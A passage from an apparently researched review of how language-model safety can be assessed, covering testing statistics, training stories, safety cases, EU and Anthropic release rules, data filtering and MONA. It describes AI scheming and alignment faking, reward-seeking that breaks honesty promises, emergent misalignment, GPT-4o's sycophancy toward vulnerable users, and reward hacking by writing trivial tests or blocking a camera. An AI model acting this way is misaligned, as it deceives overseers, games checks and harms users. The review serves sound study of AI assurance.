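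They also doubt that fixing failures as they appear will make a model safe, citing an example from Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000 serious faults, each a thousand times less likely to cause a failure. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, nearly all of the first system's faults will have caused a failure, but only about 1,000 of the second's will have. Developers who fixed every fault they saw would have eliminated nearly all failures in the first system but reduced the second's failure rate by only 1%.

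Koopman's numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured how a language model's faults are distributed. But Bloomfield and Rushby have a plausible reason to expect many rare faults, since people can ask a language model about almost anything. If they are right, a long record of fixed failures justifies much less confidence than it seems to.

### A guard needs something definite to check

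Guards work best when there is a safe state to fall back on and a simple property that signals danger, as the A340's fuel system showed. A general-purpose language model has neither. Even refusing to answer could do harm if someone is asking how to treat a child who has swallowed bleach.

The same output can be harmless or harmful depending on its use. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a passage, which may come from someone writing in a second language or from a student who wants to plagiarise. A guard that sees only the text cannot distinguish these cases. To apply a general rule such as "do no harm", it would need accurate information about the situation, which it would probably have to get from another trained model or from the one it is guarding.

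Many developers train safeguards into the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this can help but argue that nobody can assure the benefit. An internal safeguard relies on the model's interpretation of a request, so an error in that interpretation will probably affect the safeguard too.

They propose adding guards once someone has chosen a particular use. Suppose a pharmacy uses a language model to answer customers' questions. Its engineers could list the dangerous mistakes and write a small program that blocks any dose above the legal maximum. The program would not catch every mistake, but an assessor could check what it does catch.

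Bloomfield and Rushby's shorter paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), calls aligning opaque models intractable and says that engineers should stop trying to make the AI safe and start using it safely. That goes too far, because by their own account guards provide only weak assurance for a general-purpose model, which leaves much of the risk with the model itself. Their longer report is more careful and says that some systems need both approaches. If so, an assessor still needs some way to judge the model.

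### The multiplier that nobody can explain

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) uses a thought experiment to show why this is hard. A program multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in a huge table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests, and the question is whether we should then trust it to multiply.

Worden argues that a few successful tests do not justify trusting a lookup table of sums, as they would a pocket calculator. The calculator follows a short method that we can prove correct for every pair of numbers, so a few tests are enough to confirm that it follows the method. The table has no complete description shorter than itself, so checking one entry gives no evidence about the next. The prior probability that the whole table is correct is also unknown, he adds, and might be so small that no practical number of successful tests would make us confident. He argues that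 a neural network is in the same position, because the only complete theory of its behaviour is a list of billions of weights.

Suppose the table has a million entries, one for every pair of numbers from 1 to 1,000. If one entry is wrong, a tester who checks half of the table has an even chance of missing it. Checking 500,000 entries without finding a mistake therefore only doubles the odds that the table is perfect rather than wrong in one entry.

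Worden's claim that the tests provide no evidence about other cases is too strong. If the tester chose the 120 entries at random, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that no more than 2.5% of the table is wrong, even without a theory of the table. This result covers untested entries, though it is weak because it allows 25,000 wrong entries. Tests of a language model can support similar claims, provided that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask.

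Worden also says that a tractable theory of a large neural network is literally impossible because it would have to include every weight. But a system with many parts can still have a simple description. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet its pressure follows a simple law. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network they had trained to do a kind of addition got its answers. It had learned a method based on trigonometry rather than a table of answers. Nobody has come close to explaining a large language model this way, so Worden's conclusion holds in practice for now, but not in principle.

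Worden's thought experiment also differs from the assessment of a language model in assuming that nobody knows the table's origin, whereas developers know what data and rewards produced their model. If we learned that a correct multiplication program had printed the table, we would trust the table before testing it. How much confidence we can draw from knowing a model's training depends on how well anyone can predict the results of that training.

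### Training stories

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to set out such predictions in a post called *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* He asked anyone with a plan for training a safe model to write a "training story". A participant in a 2022 research programme summarised the method in *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories*.

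A training story has two parts. The training goal describes the kind of model the developer hopes to get, including how it should reach its answers. The training rationale explains why this training should produce that kind of model rather than another kind that would score equally well.

For example, a hospital might want a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The training goal is a model that looks for signs of the disease in the lungs, and the rationale is that the correctly diagnosed X-rays have these signs in common. Højmark and colleagues mention a real pneumonia model that instead learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. This worked during training because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. With a written rationale, an assessor could have challenged the specific claim that nothing else in the X-rays could predict the diagnosis.

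A training story can also include a plan for checking the rationale during training. *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* gives an example from Hubinger's post, in which researchers use tools to inspect the model's internals as it trains and stop if they find signs that it is pursuing goals of its own.

Writing a training story makes assumptions explicit, as seL4's developers did when they listed what their proof depends on. An engineer can examine most of seL4's assumptions, but the central assumption of a training story is a prediction about what training will produce. Writing the story well does not make that prediction more reliable.

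### Does counting possible goals tell us anything?

The most disputed prediction concerns scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined an argument that training is likely to produce schemers. According to the argument, a model with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to behave well during training, because good behaviour would keep training from changing that goal. Far more goals would lead a model to scheme than to do honestly what its developers want. So if training can produce any goal that leads to high scores, it will probably produce one that leads to scheming.

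Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that the same reasoning implies neural networks can never learn anything general. Suppose a network learns to sort 1,000 pictures into cats and dogs, and then sees 1,000 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the new pictures, all consistent with perfect results on the old ones. If each way were equally likely, the network would get about 500 right, and its chance of getting at least 600 right would be less than one in a billion. Real networks often get more than 900 right.

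So training is more likely to reach some of the solutions that fit the data than others, and we can't get a prior just by counting them. This also weakens Worden's argument, because a network that has learned a general method is not like a table of unrelated entries.

Carlsmith was already wary of the strict version of the argument, which treats every goal as equally likely. He put more weight on a looser version, which holds that we should take scheming seriously because so many goals could lead to it and we don't know which goals training will produce. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced models trained by the usual methods. Defenders of the looser version can also argue that the comparison with cats and dogs relies on hindsight. Researchers spent years finding techniques that make networks generalise well, and nobody has a comparable record of avoiding scheming.

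Belrose and Pope are right about the strict argument. The looser one is mainly a reason not to assume that the chance of scheming is tiny, and it cannot support a figure as specific as 25%. The success of neural networks doesn't justify a low figure either. They usually generalise well to inputs like those in training, but a schemer would also behave well in training. A better estimate requires evidence about what training does to models.

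### What training on insecure code did

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example of training with unexpected effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks with example answers whose code had security holes that the answers did not mention. All the data concerned programming.

The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included dangerous advice and statements that AI should enslave humans. On a wider set of questions, the figure was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

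For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of GPT-4o on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This copy showed almost no misalignment. The code was identical, so the difference must have come from the request, which implied whether the answer betrayed the user or gave them what they had asked for.

Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. An assessor in 2024 who knew exactly what the training data contained would therefore probably have been wrongly confident that this training could affect only the model's code.

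Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. The model also improved on several alignment tests that were not part of the training. Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment with open data and got similar results for one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, but much weaker results for others. They suspect that the newer models had less room to improve and that their own training data was not good enough.

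These experiments give developers good reason to expect narrow training to have broad effects, and some idea of their direction. The size of the effects is still hard to predict, because nearly the same training had strong effects in one model and weak effects in another.

### Forecasting which traits will spread

Several groups have recently tried to replace such rules of thumb with mathematics. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that changes in a model's traits during reinforcement learning follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. Suppose a share q of a model's answers has some trait, such as flattery, and that these answers score d points higher on average than the others. In its simplest form, the equation says that each step of training changes q by

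k × q × (1 − q) × d,

where k depends on how strongly each step adjusts the model. If k and d stay constant, the odds of the trait grow by the same factor at every step. Suppose 1% of answers contain flattery and the odds double every 100 steps. After 300 steps, flattery will appear in about 7.5% of answers, and after 1,000 steps, in 91%. A test early in training would have found little to worry about.

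A trait can spread during training even if the grader does not reward it. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 30% of the correct answers sound overconfident, compared with 10% of the wrong ones. Overall, 20% sound overconfident. If training makes every answer correct without changing how often correct answers sound overconfident, the overall figure rises to 30%, even though the grader ignores tone. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. In their experiments, estimates from the equation closely matched the changes they measured.

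Forecasting the changes before reinforcement learning begins would be more useful to an assessor. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to do this across 318 training runs. A model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning was a useful guide to its later behaviour, but reinforcement learning could still dramatically change how common a behaviour was. The forecasts improved when they also took into account how much the reward favoured each behaviour.

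A similar formula predicted how much each part of the reward would rise. After its one adjustable constant was set from a single run, the correlation between predicted and actual gains across the 318 runs was 0.79, so the predictions accounted for about 62% of the variation. That is impressive for such a simple formula, but it leaves a lot unexplained.

These forecasts also require an estimate of how common a trait is at the start. If a trait appears in one answer in a million, a developer would have to examine about three million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In the flattery example, such a trait would reach 10% of answers in about 1,700 steps. Developers can use the equation to predict how fast a known trait will spread, but not to discover one that nobody has looked for.

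### The growth of reward-seeking

Researchers did look for reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. Graders usually reward what developers want, so a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model can behave identically throughout training. Ajeya Cotra had described this danger in 2022, and Carlsmith in 2023.

To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on made-up documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. They used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the instructions because a capable model might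 recognise the test and change its behaviour.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

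The late version was much more honest than the early one if it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest if it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only under a grader that rewarded honesty would have thought training had improved it. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average. The models' choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so training had not simply made them more responsive to the documents.

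The trend varied from task to task and may not apply to models in general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a training-course project, so it is not strong evidence against the o3 result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, and that an assessor needs to know which conditions favour it.

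Training on a wide variety of tasks may favor a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model. A habit that works in only one kind of task gains strength only when that task comes up, while the general strategy can help in every task. If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, the general strategy can gain strength 100 times as often as any single habit. With enough variety, it can become dominant even if it is very rare at first.

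*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits spread. It likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. This is a problem for developers because they usually add variety to stop a model from learning a misleading shortcut, such as the one the pneumonia model learned.

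Theories of training have therefore had some success. Researchers anticipated reward-seeking years before they measured it in o3, though emergent misalignment surprised them. An assessor can use these theories to decide which failures to look for and which parts of the training to question. The theories don't yet justify a high prior that a model is safe, because they predict only how common a few known traits will become, and a strict safety claim has to cover every dangerous trait.

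### What developers' safety cases rest on

Developers have begun to present their reasons for releasing a model as safety cases. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, an influential early proposal, divide the possible arguments into four kinds:

- The model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- Control measures would stop it.
- It is trustworthy, although it could cause a catastrophe.
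- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

Inability is the easiest of these arguments to support, because developers can test what a model can do. But the argument no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough, and the developer needs one of the others. Tests are much less convincing evidence of trustworthiness. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeker may get excellent results on an alignment test because it has worked out what the test rewards.

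In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare these proposals with safety cases in older industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has sponsored templates for them. Feakins and colleagues complain that most of this work begins when the model is finished and bases the claim of safety on nobody having found a serious problem before release. Aircraft manufacturers also test their aircraft, but their main argument is that they made careful decisions throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm.

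They also found gaps in the reasoning. One template lists evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. A model might fail every hacking test its developers tried and still succeed at a kind of attack they had not considered.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers identify hazards before training, record what they did about each one at every stage, and state the risk that remains. In their example, the hazard is that a model will help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The developer cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests and then to reason about safety rules before it answers.

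This would be an improvement, especially if the record included the data and rewards at each stage. An assessor could then ask whether the rewards favoured deception, which supporters of AI safety cases have so far listed as an open problem. But most of the safeguards in the example are results of training. A record that a developer trained a model to refuse shows that the developer took the hazard seriously, though only tests can show how often the model refuses. The comparison with aircraft is therefore less helpful than it looks, because an aircraft designer can usually calculate what a thicker wing spar will do.

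The available figures are also far from the standards of older industries. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "weak assurance" for failure rates of about one in 1,000, and they suggest one in a trillion for threats to humanity's existence. These rates aren't directly comparable, since most scheming in a test would not lead to a disaster. To compare them, an assessor would need to know what fraction would, and nobody has a good estimate.

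MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written in December 2025 by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, makes a similar complaint. Refinery engineers can estimate risks from years or decades of failure records, while AI developers have benchmarks. Well-run refineries accept roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a death from any single cause. The assessor knew of no major AI developer that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. MIRI campaigns against building superhuman AI, but readers who disagree with that position could still want such an estimate.

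The same article distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, such as an emergency valve that has stuck open. Training a model to pass a test for deception can turn an evident failure into a hidden one, because the model may learn to deceive in ways the test doesn't detect. If so, the developer's safety case would look stronger after the training even though the danger had not changed.

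A safety case also helps only if the people making the decision understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that such understanding is becoming less likely, because developers are rushing and AI can now write safety documents that read well but that nobody has thought through. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would follow if part of it were wrong.

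They tried out the proposal on a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. A safety case for the underlying model would help the company judge the risk of scheming, and the company could build it into its own safety case. Barrett and colleagues report that developers do not currently supply such safety cases to customers. The company knows how its robots could injure someone, and the developer knows how it trained the model, but neither has all the information needed to judge whether the agent's code is safe to use.

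## New versions of language models: when a tested predecessor counts as evidence

Developers release new language models every few months, and many are revisions of models already in use. Testing each one thoroughly is slow, and European guidance recommends at least 20 working days for most kinds of evaluation. Developers and regulators have therefore written rules for assessing a new model less fully if an earlier one has passed. The argument, as with airliners, is that a small change to a safe design will probably leave it safe.

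### The European rule for "similarly safe" models

EU law requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Most of these developers have signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which explains how to comply. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full assessment to complete before releasing a model. Developers may skip parts of it if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model.

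The earlier model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the developer has everything needed to assess that model in full, including the weights.
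3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three more:

1. After a fresh search for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. Its scores on relevant quick benchmarks are no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other grounds to think the risk is higher.

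The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, allows a safety margin for anything it is unsure about, and justifies the result in its report to the AI Office. It still has to test the new model itself, but it does not have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to the report.

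These exemptions mostly remove outside scrutiny, and they apply when the developer believes nothing important has changed. This is a weakness because independent evaluators are most useful for finding changes the developer has missed.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the provision with the example of a developer that trains three models together, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, it can rely on that result for the other two as long as they have similar safeguards. This reasoning is convincing if Opus is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, since the weaker models presumably lack it too. It is less convincing if Opus has the capability but refuses to use it, because a smaller model may refuse less reliably.

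If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, every model that relied on it may have the same fault. Samwald and colleagues give the developer six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

The code is voluntary, and following it does not prove conclusively that a developer has obeyed the law. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. The code's signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

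Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, test models itself, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that officials prefer to start with technical discussions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

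Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that developers' own criteria still partly define compliance. The rule on similarly safe models is open to this objection because the developer decides which benchmarks are relevant and which differences are material. The AI Office can challenge those decisions only if it can see that the developer made them.

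### Anthropic's threshold, before and after 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required a comprehensive assessment of a new model if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met this standard if its effective compute had increased fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as extra computing power, so a model trained with twice the computing power by a method twice as efficient would reach the threshold. A model also met the standard after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and in techniques for getting better results from a model. Anthropic measured these improvements by the calendar because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

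If a new model was below both thresholds, Anthropic's policy required no further testing, although the official responsible for the policy could still order a full assessment. The policy compared each new model with the last fully assessed one, which prevented a gradual drift away from the tested model. Suppose each of five new models had three times the effective compute of the one before. The second would have triggered a new assessment, because it would have had nine times the effective compute of the tested model. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, none would have reached the compute threshold, and the fifth would have had 243 times the effective compute of the tested model.

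The 2024 policy was about dangerous abilities, such as helping people with basic technical training make weapons. Effective compute is a reasonable measure for that purpose because it is defined by how well a model performs. It is little help in predicting whether a model will lie or flatter, because that can change without any change in ability.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives no such number. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months on all the models it offers to the public. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For models it uses only internally, it does so when the risk from misalignment or automated research is significantly higher. It can also analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

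The new policy relies more on judgement, which may be unavoidable. In a statement about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out one of its capability thresholds was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

An advantage of the new reports is that they have to cover how models behave as well as what they can do. But for a public release, only greater capability still triggers a separate analysis. A model that behaves worse than its predecessor without being more capable could be in use for six months before a risk report covers it. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each release, describing the model and its tests, which might reveal the change if the tests covered that behavior.

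### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI did not test for the most important change in one of its updates. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

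By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

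| Check before release | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None specifically measured flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | People often like being flattered |
| Safety tests | Met the standard for release | Mostly about harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was "slightly off" | No measurement to support the impression |

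The testers' impression was the only warning from these checks, and none of them named flattery as the problem. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results of the user trial and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but the checks before release did not yet include this work.

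The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because it measured approval, partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to win approval. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would therefore do well in it. This was a common-cause failure, since the training and the test both treated users' immediate reactions as a sign of a good answer. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

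Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process. It promised to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and planned to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

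A rule based on effective compute would probably have missed the update, which came from changes to the later stages of training. The European code did not exist yet, but under its conditions an assessor could have argued that a reward for pleasing users was a known difference and that more flattery was foreseeable. However, the code applies only to systemic risks. It mentions public mental health as an example for developers to consider, so whether flattery counted would have depended on the developer's analysis.

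### How a small change in training can reverse a trend

A simple example shows how modest changes could have had such a large effect. Suppose flattering answers score 2 points lower than honest ones on the main reward and 3 points higher on users' ratings. If users' ratings make up 35% of the total reward, flattering answers score 0.25 points lower overall (0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 3), so training makes them rarer. At 45%, they score 0.25 points higher, so training makes them more common.

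Suppose also that 5% of answers are flattering at the start, and that a difference of 0.25 points halves or doubles the odds of flattery every 100 steps. After 500 steps, about 0.2% of answers will be flattering in the first case and 63% in the second, even though the two training runs differ only by ten percentage points in the weight of one reward.

Testing changes separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose flattery lowers a model's score by 0.25 points, and a developer plans three changes that each make flattery score 0.1 points higher. With any one change, flattery still lowers the score by 0.15 points, so a test of that change alone would show flattery becoming rarer. With all three, flattery raises the score by 0.05 points.

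Most changes won't cross a tipping point like this. If the weight of users' ratings rises from 10% to 20%, flattery still lowers the model's reward by a full point, and training still makes it rarer. But the two changes look equally small to an assessor. To tell them apart, the assessor needs to know how flattery affects the reward, and so must already have thought of flattery.

### How much one version tells about the next

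Two models from the same developer may behave very differently. Suppose a developer's large model cheats on 10% of tasks and an older, smaller one cheats on 60%. Because the models differ in size as well as version, an assessor could not tell how much of the gap came from size and how much from training.

If gaps like this occur, one model's cheating rate is a poor guide to another's, even when both come from the same developer, and relying on the record of a more capable model is risky. A smaller model may meet the European condition that its benchmark scores are no higher than those of the tested model, and still cheat far more often. The code also requires developers to consider known differences in tendencies, but a developer will know about a difference in cheating only if it has measured cheating in both models.

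Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run, which allows a more direct comparison. The late version adapted its honesty far more to what it believed its grader wanted, but a lot of training separated the two, so this was not a small change. Emergent misalignment is a better example of a small change with a large effect. However, the code the model was trained on was deliberately insecure, and researchers are more likely to publish a surprising result than an update that changed nothing. These cases show that behaviour can change sharply between versions, but they don't show how often this happens.

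To use an old version's record, an assessor needs a figure for φ, the confidence that the new version is no worse. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. One clearly bad update in five or six would suggest a φ of roughly 80%, but this estimate is very rough because there were so few updates, and others may have made behaviour worse without anyone noticing. In the self-driving car example, a φ of 80% was too low for the old version's record to be of much use. By the 3/p rule, supporting a φ of 99% from the record alone would take 300 consecutive updates that didn't make the model worse, or 60 years at five updates a year.

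Testing a new version directly is often easier than showing that its predecessor's results still apply. Suppose a model lies in 1% of its answers and an assessor wants to know whether the rate has doubled in the next version. About 2,300 answers from each version give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A developer can collect these quickly, so there is little reason to assume that the versions behave alike instead of testing them. If the rate is one in a million, detecting a doubling takes about 23 million answers from each version, and the assessor may have to rely on the old version's record. That record helps only if the training changes did not affect the rare behaviour, and testing that assumption would take too many answers.

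A small change in training doesn't count as a small change in behaviour unless someone has measured the behaviour or can explain why the change would not affect it. Evidence from a predecessor is strongest for abilities, where a stronger model's failure to do something dangerous is good evidence that a weaker one can't do it either. For honesty, flattery or cheating, an earlier model's good record is weak evidence, but developers can use its failures to decide what to test. For example, OpenAI can run its flattery tests on every later model, however different the training.

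## AI designs meant to be trusted before testing

An assessor can learn little about a new language model's honesty from its architecture or its predecessor's record. Some researchers have therefore proposed changes to how developers build AI systems, so that an assessor has something more definite to rely on. These include leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, not rewarding plans that people don't understand, building networks whose workings people can understand, and requiring a proof before an AI may act.

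### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers usually let a model learn about dangerous subjects and then train it to refuse questions about them. This offers little protection if they publish the model's weights, because anyone can train the refusals away, often in a few hundred steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is safer if it is never trained on the dangerous material.

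The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered the data for some of them. The filter first searched every document for terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on topics related to biological weapons. This search flagged about 8% of the training documents, and a small trained classifier could then read those and decide which to remove. The stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. The weaker version used the classifier only for the last part of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

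The researchers measured the result with questions about harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous biology. In the standard version of this test, each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

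Next, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on the same 24,453 documents, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of those topics.

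These results also suggest that a filter doesn't have to catch every relevant document. Thousands of such documents could not easily restore the knowledge, so a few hundred that the filter misses will probably not do much harm. That may not hold for larger models, which could learn more from each document.

The attack's 10,000 steps are few in absolute terms and took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find good training material harder to obtain than computing power. The documents and questions used in their experiments reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, which would deter a lone amateur more than a government.

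A more serious objection is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

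O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find a dangerous paper can read it without a model's help. This is only partly reassuring, because a model could explain the paper to a novice who would not understand it alone. A developer that keeps its model's weights private can address this risk better by controlling which documents the model may consult and giving only trusted users access to sensitive ones.

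Filtering also seems to keep facts out of a model, but not tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or obey a harmful request. An assessor can therefore use filtering to support a claim that a model lacks certain knowledge, but not a claim that it is honest. In October 2026, Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

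### Removing the reward for plans nobody understands

Dishonesty can also come from reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it, so a model can learn long plans that its developers would reject if they understood them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to remove this incentive, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

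The method changes what training tries to maximise when a model chooses an action:

- Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards.
- MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval now.

The overseer, which can be a person or another AI system, estimates how useful the model's action will be later without seeing its results. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

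Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks only that the tests are correct, so the model earns 1 point for either thorough tests or trivially easy ones. It then earns 0.6 points for the program if the tests are thorough and 1 point if they are easy. Ordinary training rewards the choice of tests with the total, which is 1.6 for thorough tests and 2 for easy ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA rewards that choice with only the 1 point for the tests themselves, so it doesn't push the model towards easy tests.

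MONA doesn't push the model towards thorough tests. If thorough tests contained more mistakes and earned only 0.95 points, MONA would still favour the easy ones. The method stops later rewards from encouraging bad behaviour, but the overseer still has to judge each step well.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments, each of which offered a way to cheat over several steps.

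| Task | What ordinary training taught | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | Write very simple tests that poor programs could pass | Lower score in training, but better programs |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide on it | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Best score possible without using nationality |
| Push one block into a hole on a grid | Block the camera that ends the game, then score twice | Push in one block, as intended |

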